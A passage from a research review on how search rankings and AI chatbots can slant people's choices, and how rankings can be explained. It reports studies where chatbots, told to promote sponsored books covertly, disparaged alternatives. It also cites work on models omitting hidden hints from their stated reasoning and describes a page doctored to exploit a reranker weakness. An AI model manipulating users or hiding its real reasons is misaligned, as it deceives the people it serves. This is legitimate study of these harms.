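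The mock pages were probably more one-sided than most real ones. On an undisguised Kadoodle page, the first six results all favoured one candidate. Participants all used the same 30 pages, which the researchers had copied with the links disabled, so no one could follow up a reference or check another site. Real voters also hear about candidates from friends, news and advertisements. Familiarity alone seems to reduce the effect. In the US online experiment, M was 38.7 percent among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3 percent among those who said they knew them well.

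Epstein and Li argue that the mock pages also understate the effect in other ways. Google often shows an answer box above the results, and people who see one click on fewer links. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested such boxes and spoken answers from digital assistants in three experiments with 1,736 Americans. According to Epstein and Li, votes shifted more when the box was slanted the same way as the results below it. An operator could also show slanted results to the same person many times, whereas the experiments allowed one session. The researchers did not check whether opinions had drifted back a week later, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect might last only hours.

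The participants' low awareness of the slant is probably more realistic than the effect on their votes. They saw only one ranking and had nothing to compare it with, which is also normal for people using a search engine. They may have been more alert than usual, because they knew they were in a study and had been told to research a decision. The effect on votes is harder to generalize. The experiments show that a strongly slanted first page can sway people who have no firm opinion, but they don't show how often real pages are that slanted.

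### Paid placement and persuasive chatbots

Shopping experiments measure influence more concretely, because people pick a product instead of reporting an attitude. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly made one book in five "sponsored", so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and anyone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time.

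Participants used either a conventional search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading language models. There were five conditions:

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
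| Chatbot instructed to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement alone barely moved choices. The search page's 22.4 percent is statistically indistinguishable from the 20 percent expected by chance. The neutral chatbot's 26.8 percent does exceed chance, but its difference from the search page is not statistically significant. Ranking had a large effect on votes in Epstein and Robertson's study, perhaps because few of their American participants had views on Tony Abbott, whereas readers have their own tastes in books. The chatbot also retrieved only five books at a time, so people could easily look at all of them. A higher position counts for less when people can still see the alternatives, as in the balanced lists of Draws and colleagues.

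Telling the chatbot to persuade made far more difference than switching from a search page to a chatbot. Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbots' descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average than those of other books, and much more likely to refer to the reader's tastes. The chatbots also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and these two tactics predicted a sponsored choice more strongly than any form of praise did. The chatbots chose their tactics during each conversation, so the association may not be causal, but it suggests that much of the persuasion consisted of making the alternatives less appealing. The five language models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

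#### What detection accuracy means

After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who said no received a detection score of zero. Those who said yes named the products they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the proportion of these that were sponsored. With the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22.3 percent of participants reported bias, but on average 80.1 percent of the products named by those who did were sponsored, which gives the overall detection figure of 17.9 percent.

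On the search page, by contrast, the products that suspicious participants named were sponsored only 24.4 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. The overall score of 2.9 percent implies that about 12 percent of people reported bias there. Some searchers evidently suspect a slant but cannot say where it is. A study that measures only how many people report bias, as Epstein and Li's did, will count these lucky guesses as detections.

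#### Labels

When Salvi and colleagues warned participants in advance and labelled the sponsored books, the share who chose one fell from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, a difference that is not statistically significant. Based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. They ran the labelled condition a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison is somewhat less reliable than one within a single experiment. Even with the largest plausible reduction, participants would still choose sponsored books more than twice as often as expected by chance.

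Labels raised detection accuracy to 35.1 percent, which still seems low given that the labels were plainly visible. This may be partly because of the question, since somebody who saw a "Sponsored" label might reasonably answer that the chatbot had been open about its promotion and was therefore not biased. Salvi and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people noticed the label but did not apply it to the chatbot's arguments. A label shows which product somebody paid to promote, but not that the chatbot has been talking down the other four.

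The experiment had no search page with labels, so it can't show whether labels work on conventional advertisements. It also doesn't rule out that other kinds of warning could work, and some have reduced the influence of slanted rankings.

#### Did people regret their choices?

Participants could keep their book or take one dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots produced genuine conviction, since people kept sponsored books as often as other books. But most participants in every condition gave up a book with an average price of $7.40 for a dollar, so their conviction can't have been very strong.

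The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by a negligible 1.2 points with the search page. If about 35 percent had kept the book at first, a 5-point fall means one in seven of them changed their minds. The sponsorship mattered to these people, and they had not worked it out for themselves. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along.

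### A doctored page in a trusted ranking

The slants described so far came from whoever ran the system, but publishers can also manipulate a ranking. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito et al., 2026) used three workshops with 21 participants at the University of Glasgow to test whether people would notice this.

The participants searched Wikipedia for "famous doctor", first with a system that matched keywords and then with a reranker that took account of meaning. The keyword system returned poor results, but the reranker returned mostly biographies of doctors, which impressed the participants. They later used the reranker to search for "Tylenol", an American painkiller brand. The researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and snippet of a biography that would normally have ranked 17th. The first two words exploit a known weakness in the reranker.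 The biography rose into the top five results, the only ones the participants saw.

The participants at first accepted the ranking as genuine, and one group noted that the results seemed "quite relevant". They began to doubt the biography only after the facilitators had repeatedly asked them to look more closely, and their guesses about the cause varied. One participant suspected that the system had hallucinated the result, and another suspected a publicity stunt. Rezk and colleagues conclude that the participants had come to trust the reranker during the earlier tasks and so examined it less critically.

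This qualitative study did not count how many people noticed at each stage, and it had no comparison group that saw the doctored page in the weaker system, so the role of trust is an interpretation. The failure to notice is still striking, because the participants had volunteered for a workshop on auditing search results and had spent much of the session looking for faults. They did find some, remarking, for example, that the famous doctors were mostly dead European men. People can see from a list alone that it lacks women, but they need some idea of what else could have been there to recognise that a page doesn't belong in fifth place.

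### Slanted answers and repeated exposure

When a language model writes the answer, searchers may read that one text instead of comparing several pages. In a preregistered experiment with 2,004 people, researchers placed AI-written summaries stressing either benefits or harms on mock results pages about four disputed topics. People who saw a summary expressed attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its position than people who saw none. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle increased its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy preferences.

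*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), another preregistered experiment, varied both the slant of AI search results about ranked-choice voting and how much the system flattered the user. The slant strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect. People who already knew of ranked-choice voting were less affected, as were people familiar with the candidates in the earlier experiments. Those who believed that machines are generally objective were more affected. Oddly, people with more prior trust in AI were less susceptible to the slant, which suggests that trusting AI and believing it impartial are separate attitudes.

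Most of these experiments exposed people to a slant only once, so they don't show what happens when people see the same slant repeatedly. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a paper in the line of research that Epstein and Robertson began, cites evidence that repeated exposure to similarly slanted content had an additive effect in simulations of Google, X and Amazon's Alexa. Those participants were undecided voters, evenly split between two candidates at the start, so the result may not apply to people who already hold a firm view.

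Hiding its intentions seems to make a chatbot less persuasive. In the bookshop, the chatbot that did so persuaded a third fewer people than the one that promoted openly, because it had to give up some of its most effective tactics. A slanted search ranking may lose less persuasive power when the slant is hidden, because the operator does not have to argue. The searcher asks the question and can find the arguments in the pages the operator selected.

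## How can the ranking of a particular page be explained?

An explanation tells the user why a particular result appeared where it did. It is faithful if it identifies the factors that actually determined the ranking, though an unfaithful explanation may also sound plausible. The searchers in the experiments above saw only the list of results, with no explanation.

If a ranker is simple enough, anyone can work out a faithful explanation by hand. Suppose that a search engine rates every page from 0 to 1 on three ranking signals and combines them like this:

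score = 0.5 × text match + 0.3 × links + 0.2 × freshness

| | Text match | Links | Freshness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
| Page B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Contribution to B's lead | −0.15 | +0.12 | +0.14 | +0.11 |

The last row multiplies each difference between the pages by the signal's weight. Page A matches the query better, which puts B 0.15 behind, but B gains 0.12 from its links and 0.14 from being more recent. Together these differences account for B's entire lead of 0.11. Without the freshness signal, A would have won by 0.03. A would also overtake B if its links rating rose from 0.4 to above 0.77. Improving A's text would not be enough, because a perfect match would add only 0.05.

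A neural reranker processes the words of the query and the page together through many layers of arithmetic, in which the effect of one word depends on the others. For example, "bank" may move the score in a different direction next to "river" than next to "loan". The model has millions of weights, and no single weight represents a factor such as links, so it offers no table of how much each factor contributed to the score. Researchers therefore have to approximate an explanation by experimenting on the ranker from outside, tracing the calculation inside it, or building a different ranker that people can read.

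### Deleting words

Singh (2018), in *EXS*, described a search system of that name, built with Avishek Anand, that experiments on a ranker from outside. It adapts LIME, a method for explaining programs that sort items into categories. LIME relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply around a single case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. To explain why a page is in the top ten, EXS takes these steps:

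1. It makes 2,000 copies of the page and deletes random words from each.
2. It has the ranker score every copy. A copy counts as relevant if it scores higher than the page in tenth place, and as irrelevant otherwise.
3. It fits a simple linear model that predicts this label from the words that remain.
4. It shows the model's word weights as a bar chart. A word has a large positive weight if copies without it tend to fall out of the top ten.

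Singh demonstrated EXS on news articles with the query "Rail Strikes". To explain why the top article was relevant, EXS gave positive weights to words such as "unrest" and "walkouts" and a negative one to "jimmy". EXS can also explain why one article ranked above another. It repeats the procedure on the higher article but uses the lower one's score as the threshold. In the demonstration, the words that made the difference were "railway" and "union".

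EXS can also show how the ranker interpreted a query by adding up the word weights from all the top results. For "Rail Strikes", "transport" and "union" had high total weights, so the ranker had evidently linked the query to industrial action. Such totals could also show someone who typed "jaguar" that the ranker was favouring pages about the animal.

When the method compares two articles, it never examines the words of the lower one, so it cannot show that a flaw in that article decided the order. If a page scores so far above tenth place that no deletion pushes it out, every copy gets the same label and the linear model has nothing to learn from. Singh offers two alternatives that may help with this problem, grading each copy either by its rank or by its score as a fraction of the top result's. A linear model also treats each word's contribution as separate, although "strike" may matter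 much more when "rail" is present.

EXS can find causes only in the text. If it were used to explain page B's rank in the invented search engine, deleting words would lower B's text match and its rank, so the text would appear to be the reason for B's position. The links and freshness that actually put B ahead of A would not appear in the chart. Searchers also can't run EXS on a commercial engine, because they have no way to submit 2,000 altered pages to its ranker.

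### Dividing the credit

Game theorists devised Shapley values to divide a joint payoff fairly among players, and the same calculation can divide credit among words or signals that work together. Suppose that a page scores 0 without the words "rail" and "strike", 1 with only "rail", 2 with only "strike" and 6 with both. Adding "rail" first gains 1 point, but adding it after "strike" gains 4, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. "Strike" gains 2 or 5 and gets 3.5. The two values add up to 6. With m features, the value of feature i is

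φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

where S runs through every set of features that excludes i, |S| is the number of features in S, and V(S) is the outcome when the ranker can use only the features in S. Twenty features already give more than a million sets, so in practice software estimates the sum from a sample.

V must be a number in the formula, so a ranking has to be converted into one. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) masks some of the features on every page, ranks the pages again, and uses the similarity between the new order and the original as V. *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) instead uses a standard measure of the list's quality, which is higher when relevant pages are near the top.

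An explanation can change completely depending on whether it measures a list's similarity to the original order or the list's quality. Suppose a hidden signal lifts the operator's own products above better ones. Heuss and colleagues' measure would give the signal a lot of credit because it strongly affects the order, but a measure of quality would probably give it a negative value because it makes the list worse. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that Heuss and colleagues' method violates basic rules, such as the rule that all the credits must add up to the total, while Heuss and colleagues say that it satisfies them. The two groups seem to disagree because they are dividing up different totals. Similarity to the original order seems more useful to someone worried about a slanted selection. Quality works as a check only if somebody independent has judged the pages, and Chowdhury and colleagues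 note that such judgments are often unavailable. They suggest inferring relevance from the ranker's own scores instead, but a slanted ranker would then help define the quality it is measured by.

### Finding the smallest edit

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change that would have produced a different result. In *CREDENCE*, Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues (2023) built a tool that looks for the fewest sentences whose removal would push a page out of the top ten. It tries removing single sentences first, starting with those that contain the most query words, then pairs and larger groups, so the first set that works is as small as possible.

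One tool explains a page's ranking by showing how edits to the page or the query would change it. In one example, a fake news article about microchips in vaccines ranks third for "covid outbreak". Removing its first and last sentences, the only ones that mention both "covid" and "outbreak", drops it to 11th. Adding "5G" to the query raises the article to second, and adding "5G microchip" raises it to first. *Counterfactual Editing for Search Result Explanation* (2023) similarly looks for the smallest change to a query that makes a lower page overtake a higher one.

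Counterfactuals have an advantage over word weights because the tool checks each one by running the actual ranker. If it reports that an edit drops the article to 11th, the article does fall to 11th. But many edits might have the same effect, and the tool's assumptions determine which one it finds. Rorseth and colleagues assume that rank depends only on the page's text, so their tool, like EXS, would miss the effects of links and freshness.

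### Opening up the ranker

Some designs let people read part of the explanation directly from the ranker. *Helping results assessment by adding explainable elements to the deep relevance matching* (Chios and Verberne, 2020) used the same type of neural ranker that Singh had explained from outside. This ranker scores the match for each query word separately, then combines the scores using weights that add up to 1. Chios and Verberne showed the weights in a doughnut chart. For the query "Nobel prize winners", "Nobel" had the largest slice.

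The chart accurately shows the weights the ranker multiplies by, but these depend only on the query and are the same for every page, so they can't explain why one page ranked above another. The match scores, which do differ between pages, still come from a neural network. Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Information Retrieval*, found that most rankers described as interpretable by design are only partly interpretable.

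Other researchers trace the calculation inside an existing model. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, studied a small cross-encoder, a type of reranker that reads the query and the page together. They gave it pairs of nearly identical texts, such as a sentence about Quebec and the same sentence with an extra "Quebec" at the end. They then copied the activity of one component at a time from the run with the extra word into the run without it, and checked whether the score rose. If it did, that component carried information about the extra word.

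Lu and colleagues found components in a ranking model that match query words to identical or related words on the page, and later components that add up the matches and give more weight to rare words. This closely resembles BM25, a standard formula that counts query words on a page, giving more weight to rare words, less to each repetition, and a lower score to longer pages. The main difference is that the model also counts related words, so "Toronto" can partly stand in for "Quebec". The researchers tested this account by editing the number that stores a word's rarity, and the scores of pages repeating that word mostly changed as predicted.

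A linear formula built from these parts had a median correlation of 0.84 with the model's scores, compared with 0.46 for ordinary BM25. That is impressive for such a simple formula, but it still leaves almost 30 percent of the variation in scores unexplained. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from components they did not examine or from knowledge the model learned in training.

The account may not apply to other rerankers. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) compared three cross-encoders and confirmed that matching components are important. But the smallest model, from the same family as the one Lu and colleagues studied, seemed to detect signs that a page was irrelevant, while the two larger ones detected signs of relevance.

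#### Naming the concepts in an embedding

Rankings from embedding models, such as the one behind Google's RankEmbed, are hard to explain because the model turns each page into an embedding, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. Park, Kim and Ko (*Decoding Dense Embeddings*, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express each embedding as a combination of a few concepts from a large dictionary. They had a language model describe each concept based on the passages in which it was strongest. For example, a passage about prices in the 1960s scored highest on a concept labelled "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960".

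Park and colleagues showed participants the concepts for a query and two passages and asked which passage the embedding model would rank higher. Participants were right 90 to 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is a demanding test of an explanation because participants must use it to predict what the model does.

However, the concepts describe a simplified copy of the model. When Park and colleagues rebuilt the embeddings from about 32 concepts per passage, a standard accuracy score fell from 0.411 to 0.328. With 128 concepts, the score rose to 0.371, but the concepts became harder to interpret. A language model asked to pick out the unrelated passage in a group of ten succeeded 76 percent of the time, down from 86 percent.

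Park and colleagues also built a search system that ranks pages directly by the concepts they share with the query. Its best version scored 0.368, about twice BM25's 0.183 but below the original model's 0.411. Because the system uses these concepts to rank pages, the explanation does not have to approximate the ranking process, although the concepts' labels could still be misleading.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

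Two common tests check an explanation by changing which features the ranker can use. A sufficiency test keeps only the features named in the explanation and checks whether the ranking stays the same. A completeness test removes those features and checks whether the ranking changes. In the invented search engine, the explanation that B ranks above A because of links and freshness passes both tests. With only those two signals, B leads by 0.42 to 0.16, and without them, A leads by 0.45 to 0.30.

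Tests that check an explanation by removing words from the page are less reliable for a neural ranker. A page with half its words missing is unlike the texts the ranker was trained on, so its score may fall because the text is garbled, not because the missing words mattered. To avoid this problem, researchers can build a known cause into a ranker and check whether the explanation includes it.

Heuss and colleagues used an invented ranker of job applicants. It added up each applicant's skills, experience and grades, then cut the total by 30 percent for graduates of one university. Applicants who didn't meet the job requirements lost 90 percent of their score, unless they came from a second, favoured university. They compared their explanation method with one that explains each applicant's score separately and one that picks out the most important features.

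All three methods detected that the ranker favoured the second university. Only the method that considered the whole list gave the university more weight when the ranker had marked down a strong applicant from the first. It also correctly gave almost no weight to the job requirements when every applicant met them, whereas the method that assessed applicants separately still gave them weight.

The test used only five small scenarios, which the researchers had designed themselves. The successful method also gave the university more weight in a scenario without bias, where the ranker had to use the university to compare grades from different marking systems. An investigator can therefore use a high weight to decide which feature to examine, but still has to find out why that feature mattered.

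Many explanation methods have not been tested this way. According to Anand and colleagues, studies of search often rely on a few persuasive examples. They include EXS in this criticism, which carries some weight because Anand helped build EXS. Singh and Anand had not measured how closely EXS's linear models matched the ranker they were explaining, although other researchers later measured this for LIME explanations of neural rankers.

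#### When methods disagree

Different methods often explain the same result differently. Anand and colleagues describe a comparison between LIME and DeepSHAP, which measures each word's effect relative to a reference document chosen by the researcher. The two methods largely agreed on the most important words with some reference documents, but not with others. DeepSHAP's explanations also changed with the reference document. *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (Rahimi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that the researchers who made the comparison found the disagreement concerning, especially because there was no known correct explanation to settle it.

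Two correct explanations of a page's ranking can conflict if they compare the page with different things. In the invented search engine, page A's freshness rating is 0.2. This adds 0.04 to its score compared with a page rated 0, but subtracts 0.06 compared with an average page, rated 0.5. The first comparison makes freshness look like a strength, and the second makes it look like a weakness. An operator that picks the comparison can therefore mislead readers without stating anything false, so readers need to know what an explanation compares the page with.

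### Reasons written by a language model

Explanations in ordinary language are easier to read than word weights, but they may have less to do with the ranking. Rahimi and colleagues trained a model to describe in a few words which aspect of a query a page covers. For the query "Obamacare", a good description of one page would be "impacts on medicare tax". Searchers may well find this useful, but the model's only inputs are the query and the page, so it would produce the same phrase if the operator had promoted the page for money.

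Some language models that rerank candidates write out their reasoning first. The reasoning usually agrees with the final ranking, but this does not show that it determined the ranking. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) examined two systems that rank products or other items for 100 users. The order in which the reasoning first mentioned the items matched the final ranking almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.983 and 1.0. A model that chose the order for other reasons and then wrote a justification would produce the same agreement.

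*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models used a hidden hint to reach an answer and then left it out of their stated reasoning. The experiments show that a fluent explanation can omit the main cause of a result, though they did not involve search. In a ranking, that cause might be a brand name or an instruction from the operator.

Rerankers may not need the reasoning they write. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (Jedidi, 2025) found that a reranker ranked passages better with its reasoning switched off. The reasoning had pushed its scores towards the extremes, so it gave too little credit to partly relevant passages. The reasoning therefore influenced the scores, but a model that ranks well without it must have another basis for its rankings.

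*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends a more direct test, which is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the reasoning is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. Asking a model for better reasons may not make its answer depend on them more. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), researchers told a model judging the sentiment of 100 texts to explain why each step was necessary. It wrote more steps, but a measure of how much the answer depended on them rose only from 14.1 to 15.4 percent.

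Changing the reranker's design may be more effective. *Re³Rank* (2026) trains two components together to improve the ranking. The first writes out its reasoning, and the second reads this reasoning along with the question and the candidates, then scores the candidates. The reasoning can therefore affect the scores directly, although the second component could still respond to something in the text other than its stated argument.

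### The page that never reached the ranker

If the invented search engine also had a page C, rated 0.95 for text match, 0.9 for links and 0.9 for freshness, C would score 0.925, far ahead of B. But if the first stage collects only pages containing the searcher's exact words, and C uses a synonym, C never enters the candidate set. The ranker never scores it, and B comes first. The explanation of B's lead over A is still −0.15, +0.12 and +0.14, and it still passes both tests of faithfulness, but it doesn't mention C, even though B is at the top because C is absent.

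Reranking cannot correct this kind of omission. Jaenich, McDonald and Ounis (2024), in *Query Exposure Prediction for Groups of Documents in Rankings*, studied how much attention groups of pages receive, such as articles about a particular region. They used a standard formula that gives a page at position p an exposure of

1 / log₂(p + 1)

A page in first place gets an exposure of 1, and a page in fifth place gets 0.39. In a ranking of 100 pages, a group with two pages can get a total exposure of at most 1.63, by taking the top two places. A group with 20 pages gets about 3.1 even if they are all at the very bottom. Jaenich and colleagues conclude that adding more of a group's pages to the candidate set can raise its exposure much more than moving its existing pages up.

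The formula gives the 100th result 15 percent of the exposure of the first, which is generous because few searchers look that far. On a page of ten results, the last three together get an exposure of 0.91, less than the first result alone. Order therefore matters more in ordinary web search than the longer ranking suggests. In either ranking, a page outside the candidate set gets no exposure. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same point about generative search, where later stages cannot recover a document that the retriever has missed.

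Factors other than relevance also affect which pages are retrieved. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that embedding models score a text higher if it repeats the name mentioned in the query, and lower if it is long. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models could find Wikipedia entries that have a recorded connection to the query. A search based on "Romanesque architecture", for instance, should find a Romanesque church. They mixed each target entry with 799 unrelated ones and checked whether it ranked in the top 50. Contriever, a widely used model, succeeded about 11 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for random selection.

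Some of these connections are loose, and a searcher might not have wanted every target. Still, Taghavi and colleagues used only an entry's embedding to predict how often a model would miss it, and their predictions correlated with the actual miss rates at 0.64 to 0.78 across eight models. An operator could therefore identify many hard-to-find pages before anyone searched for them.

Researchers can also measure how unevenly a system retrieves documents across its whole collection. They estimate how easily queries retrieve each document and summarise the differences with a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A high value does not prove that the system is unfair. *T-Retrievability* (2025) points out that some documents are relevant to more queries than others, so even a good system will retrieve them more often.

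#### Explaining an absence

Database researchers developed "why-not" explanations for items missing from the results of a query. In *High-Level Why-Not Explanations using Ontologies* (2014), ten Cate, Civili and colleagues look for the most general reason that applies. If a search for hotels with pools omits a particular hostel, it may be more informative to learn that no hostel in the database has a pool than that this one doesn't. Unlike a database item, which is missing only if it fails the query's conditions, a web page can match a query and still be missing because other pages scored higher.

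In *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, Chandna and Sen (2024) look for words that would move a page into the top results if added to it. For each query, they train a simple model to distinguish top-ranked pages from others by their words. They then find additions that would change how this model classifies the page, and test them on the real ranker. For example, a page might need to include the searcher's exact words.

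Chandna and Sen report that the words suggested by their method improved a page's rank in about 70 percent of cases on average. This figure counts any improvement, even from 400th to 399th place, although the original question was why the page was not in the top ten. Simpler methods also did fairly well. On one collection ranked by BM25, adding whichever query words the page lacked improved its rank half the time, compared with 69 percent for the best version of their method. On another collection, with a neural ranker, adding words from the top five results matched their method at 75 percent.

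A person can ask why C is missing only if they know it exists. A publisher can ask about its own page, but a searcher usually has no missing page in mind. Rorseth and colleagues' tool partly solves this problem by taking a page from the results and looking for similar ones that did not make the top ten. For the vaccine article, it found a near-copy that lacked the words "covid" and "outbreak". This required access to the whole collection, which the operator of a commercial search engine does not share.

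## Do explanations and warnings help searchers judge results?

A faithful explanation does little for searchers who never open it or learn nothing new from it. Researchers have tested explanations and warnings on ordinary people, but measured success in different ways. An explanation may help people find what they need faster, and it may make them trust the results more, whether or not the results deserve it. Their trust is better placed only if they rely more on fair results and less on slanted ones. Detecting manipulation is harder, because people have to recognise that someone slanted the selection on purpose.

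### What searchers ask for

Juneja, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*, interviewed 12 people in the United States with no background in computing. They first asked what extra information would help participants judge search results. Participants wanted page previews, longer descriptions, pictures and signs of credibility such as dates or ratings. Nobody asked for an explanation of the ranking, although an earlier survey had raised the idea.

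Participants said they questioned the selection mainly when something looked wrong, such as an irrelevant result, an unfamiliar site or an advertisement at the top of the page. Some also wondered why one result ranked above another. A slanted selection of good pages from well-known sites would raise few of these doubts.

The survey had asked the same 12 people how helpful explanations would be for different kinds of search:

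| Kind of search | Not helpful | Somewhat helpful | Very helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question with one clear answer, such as an election date | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| An open-ended question, such as what to do in Seattle | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Learning about a topic, such as the war in Ukraine | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Advice, such as how to bake a cake | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Finding a product or service | 2 | 4 | 6 |

These ratings probably overstate the demand, because participants were rating an imagined feature and two of them never understood what an explanation was, even after seeing examples. In the interviews, participants wanted explanations mostly for complex or important searches, such as medical ones, and only if the explanations were short. One wanted to know why a page about blood pressure had appeared but did not care how Google had picked a cake recipe.

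Participants saw the least need for explanations when a search engine gives a single answer in a box, because they expected the answer to be right, but these answers are sometimes wrong. Juneja and colleagues point out that in 2017 Google answered the query "presidents in the klan" with the names of American presidents, although there is no evidence that any president belonged to the Ku Klux Klan.

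### What searchers already believe about ranking

People interpret explanations using their own informal theories of how search works, and some of these theories are wrong. Juneja and colleagues cite research by Thomas and colleagues in which searchers believed that search engines sell higher positions in the ordinary results as well as advertisements. They also cite Hendry and Efthimiadis, who asked students to sketch how a search engine works and found several misconceptions in the drawings.

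Thomas and colleagues also asked people why each result had appeared. According to Rahimi and colleagues, under 1 percent mentioned diversity, meaning the search engine's efforts to cover different aspects of a query. People who don't know that search engines deliberately mix their results may take a varied page as a representative sample of what the web contains, whereas those who wrongly believe that every rank is for sale may distrust a fair list.

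Many people also treat a high rank as evidence of quality. One of the 12 interviewees judged a source probably trustworthy "because it's ranked on Google here", without knowing why Google had ranked it there. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2012 Pew survey in which 66 percent of search engine users called search engines a fair and unbiased source of information. An operator's explanation may simply reassure people who think this way.

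### Google's "About this result" panel

Google introduced a panel called "About this result" in early 2021. Searchers open it by clicking three dots beside a result. At first it mainly described the result's website, using Wikipedia where possible. In July 2021, Google announced that the panel would also show how the result related to the search (Tucker, 2021, *Learn more*).

*Google's 'About this result' Explained*, from Practical Ecommerce, describes the panel for one result of the query "best waterfall trails in NY". The panel listed three search terms that appeared on the page ("best", "waterfall" and "trails") and some related ones, such as "falls". It also indicated that the page had suitable images, was recent and in English, seemed relevant to searches from the United States, and had links from other sites that used the search terms.

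The statements in Google's "About this result" panel may all be true, but they would also be true of many pages that Google ranked lower. They show that the page was eligible to appear, but not why it ranked above the others. On its help page, Google describes them as "a few relationships" between the search and the result. But 9to5Google's *Google's 'About this result' panel will explain why each link appeared* (2021) quotes the company calling them "some of these most important factors used".

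The statements on the help page cover words, links, location, language, date and type of content. They don't cover clicks or the quality score, although Google's engineers have described both as central to its ranking. They also don't give weights, compare the page with nearby results or identify the pages it outranked. Google concedes that a statement may sometimes seem incorrect, for instance because the page has changed since Google last visited it.

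Most of the interviewees found this part of the panel too broad or too obvious. One said it was not much help to learn that a result suited a region as large as the United States. None of the 12 had known about the panel or Bing's similar one. Yet Google reported in 2022 that people had used its panel more than 2.4 billion times since the launch. That figure does not show how many people used it or whether they read the reasons for the ranking. Google seems to have kept the panel inconspicuous on purpose. At the launch, Paul Haahr, a Google search engineer, told Search Engine Roundtable that the feature should not be too "in your face" (*Google Launched The About This Result Snippet Feature*).

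The interviewees were more enthusiastic about the options to remove a result and send feedback, which made them feel they had a say. But their influence may be small. According to Practical Ecommerce, removing a result affects only the results of the person who removed it, and Google has not confirmed that such actions influence its ranking.

The panel may be more useful for judging a website than for understanding its rank. According to Google's *Learn more about a web page*, the panel can show how a site describes itself, when Google first indexed it and what other sites say about it. Google tries to include pages that the site does not control. But Google selects those pages, so they are not an independent check for someone who suspects Google of slanting the results.

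The panel does not appear on blended results such as shops and news, according to Practical Ecommerce. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Swaps Three Dots With Question Mark For About This Site* (2025) reports that Google was again testing a question mark in place of the three dots, which might make the panel easier to find. Budaraju announced in *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (October 2026) that Google would add context about sources to AI Overviews and AI Mode. This will include notes on why the links matter, according to Gangwar's *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (2026). A note can correctly describe why a link is useful without explaining why the system chose it.

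### Finding the right page faster

An explanation can be useful without revealing anything about the ranking. Rahimi and colleagues tested this before building GenEx, the model described in the previous section, which writes short descriptions of pages. They took 36 Wikipedia articles and treated each section as a separate document about one aspect of the article's subject. Online workers read a description of what a searcher wanted to know, then picked the one relevant document out of five. They saw the usual snippets, either alone or with a short explanation beside each.

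The 51 workers made 1,440 judgments, half of them with explanations. With explanations, the share of correct answers rose from 66 to 91 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. The average time for a correct answer fell by 35 percent, from 35.7 to 23.1 seconds. Rahimi and colleagues also report a smaller reduction of 22 percent, from 32.4 to 25.4 seconds. This apparently covers only the 167 questions that most workers answered correctly both with and without explanations, so it is probably the better measure of speed.

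Both figures describe an ideal case. The researchers produced the search results and explanations by hand, so every explanation was accurate. An explanation that names exactly the aspect a worker is looking for nearly tells the worker the answer. The researchers later asked people to compare explanations generated by GenEx with those from the strongest rival method, and a majority preferred GenEx's in 73 percent of cases. That comparison does not show whether GenEx's explanations save searchers time.

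Juneja and colleagues warn that features designed for efficiency can lead people to evaluate results less critically. They contrast these with Microsoft's Search Coach, a tool that encourages people to pause and look for outside information about a source. If every page in a list favours the same seller, helping searchers choose faster does not correct that slant.

### Feeling informed

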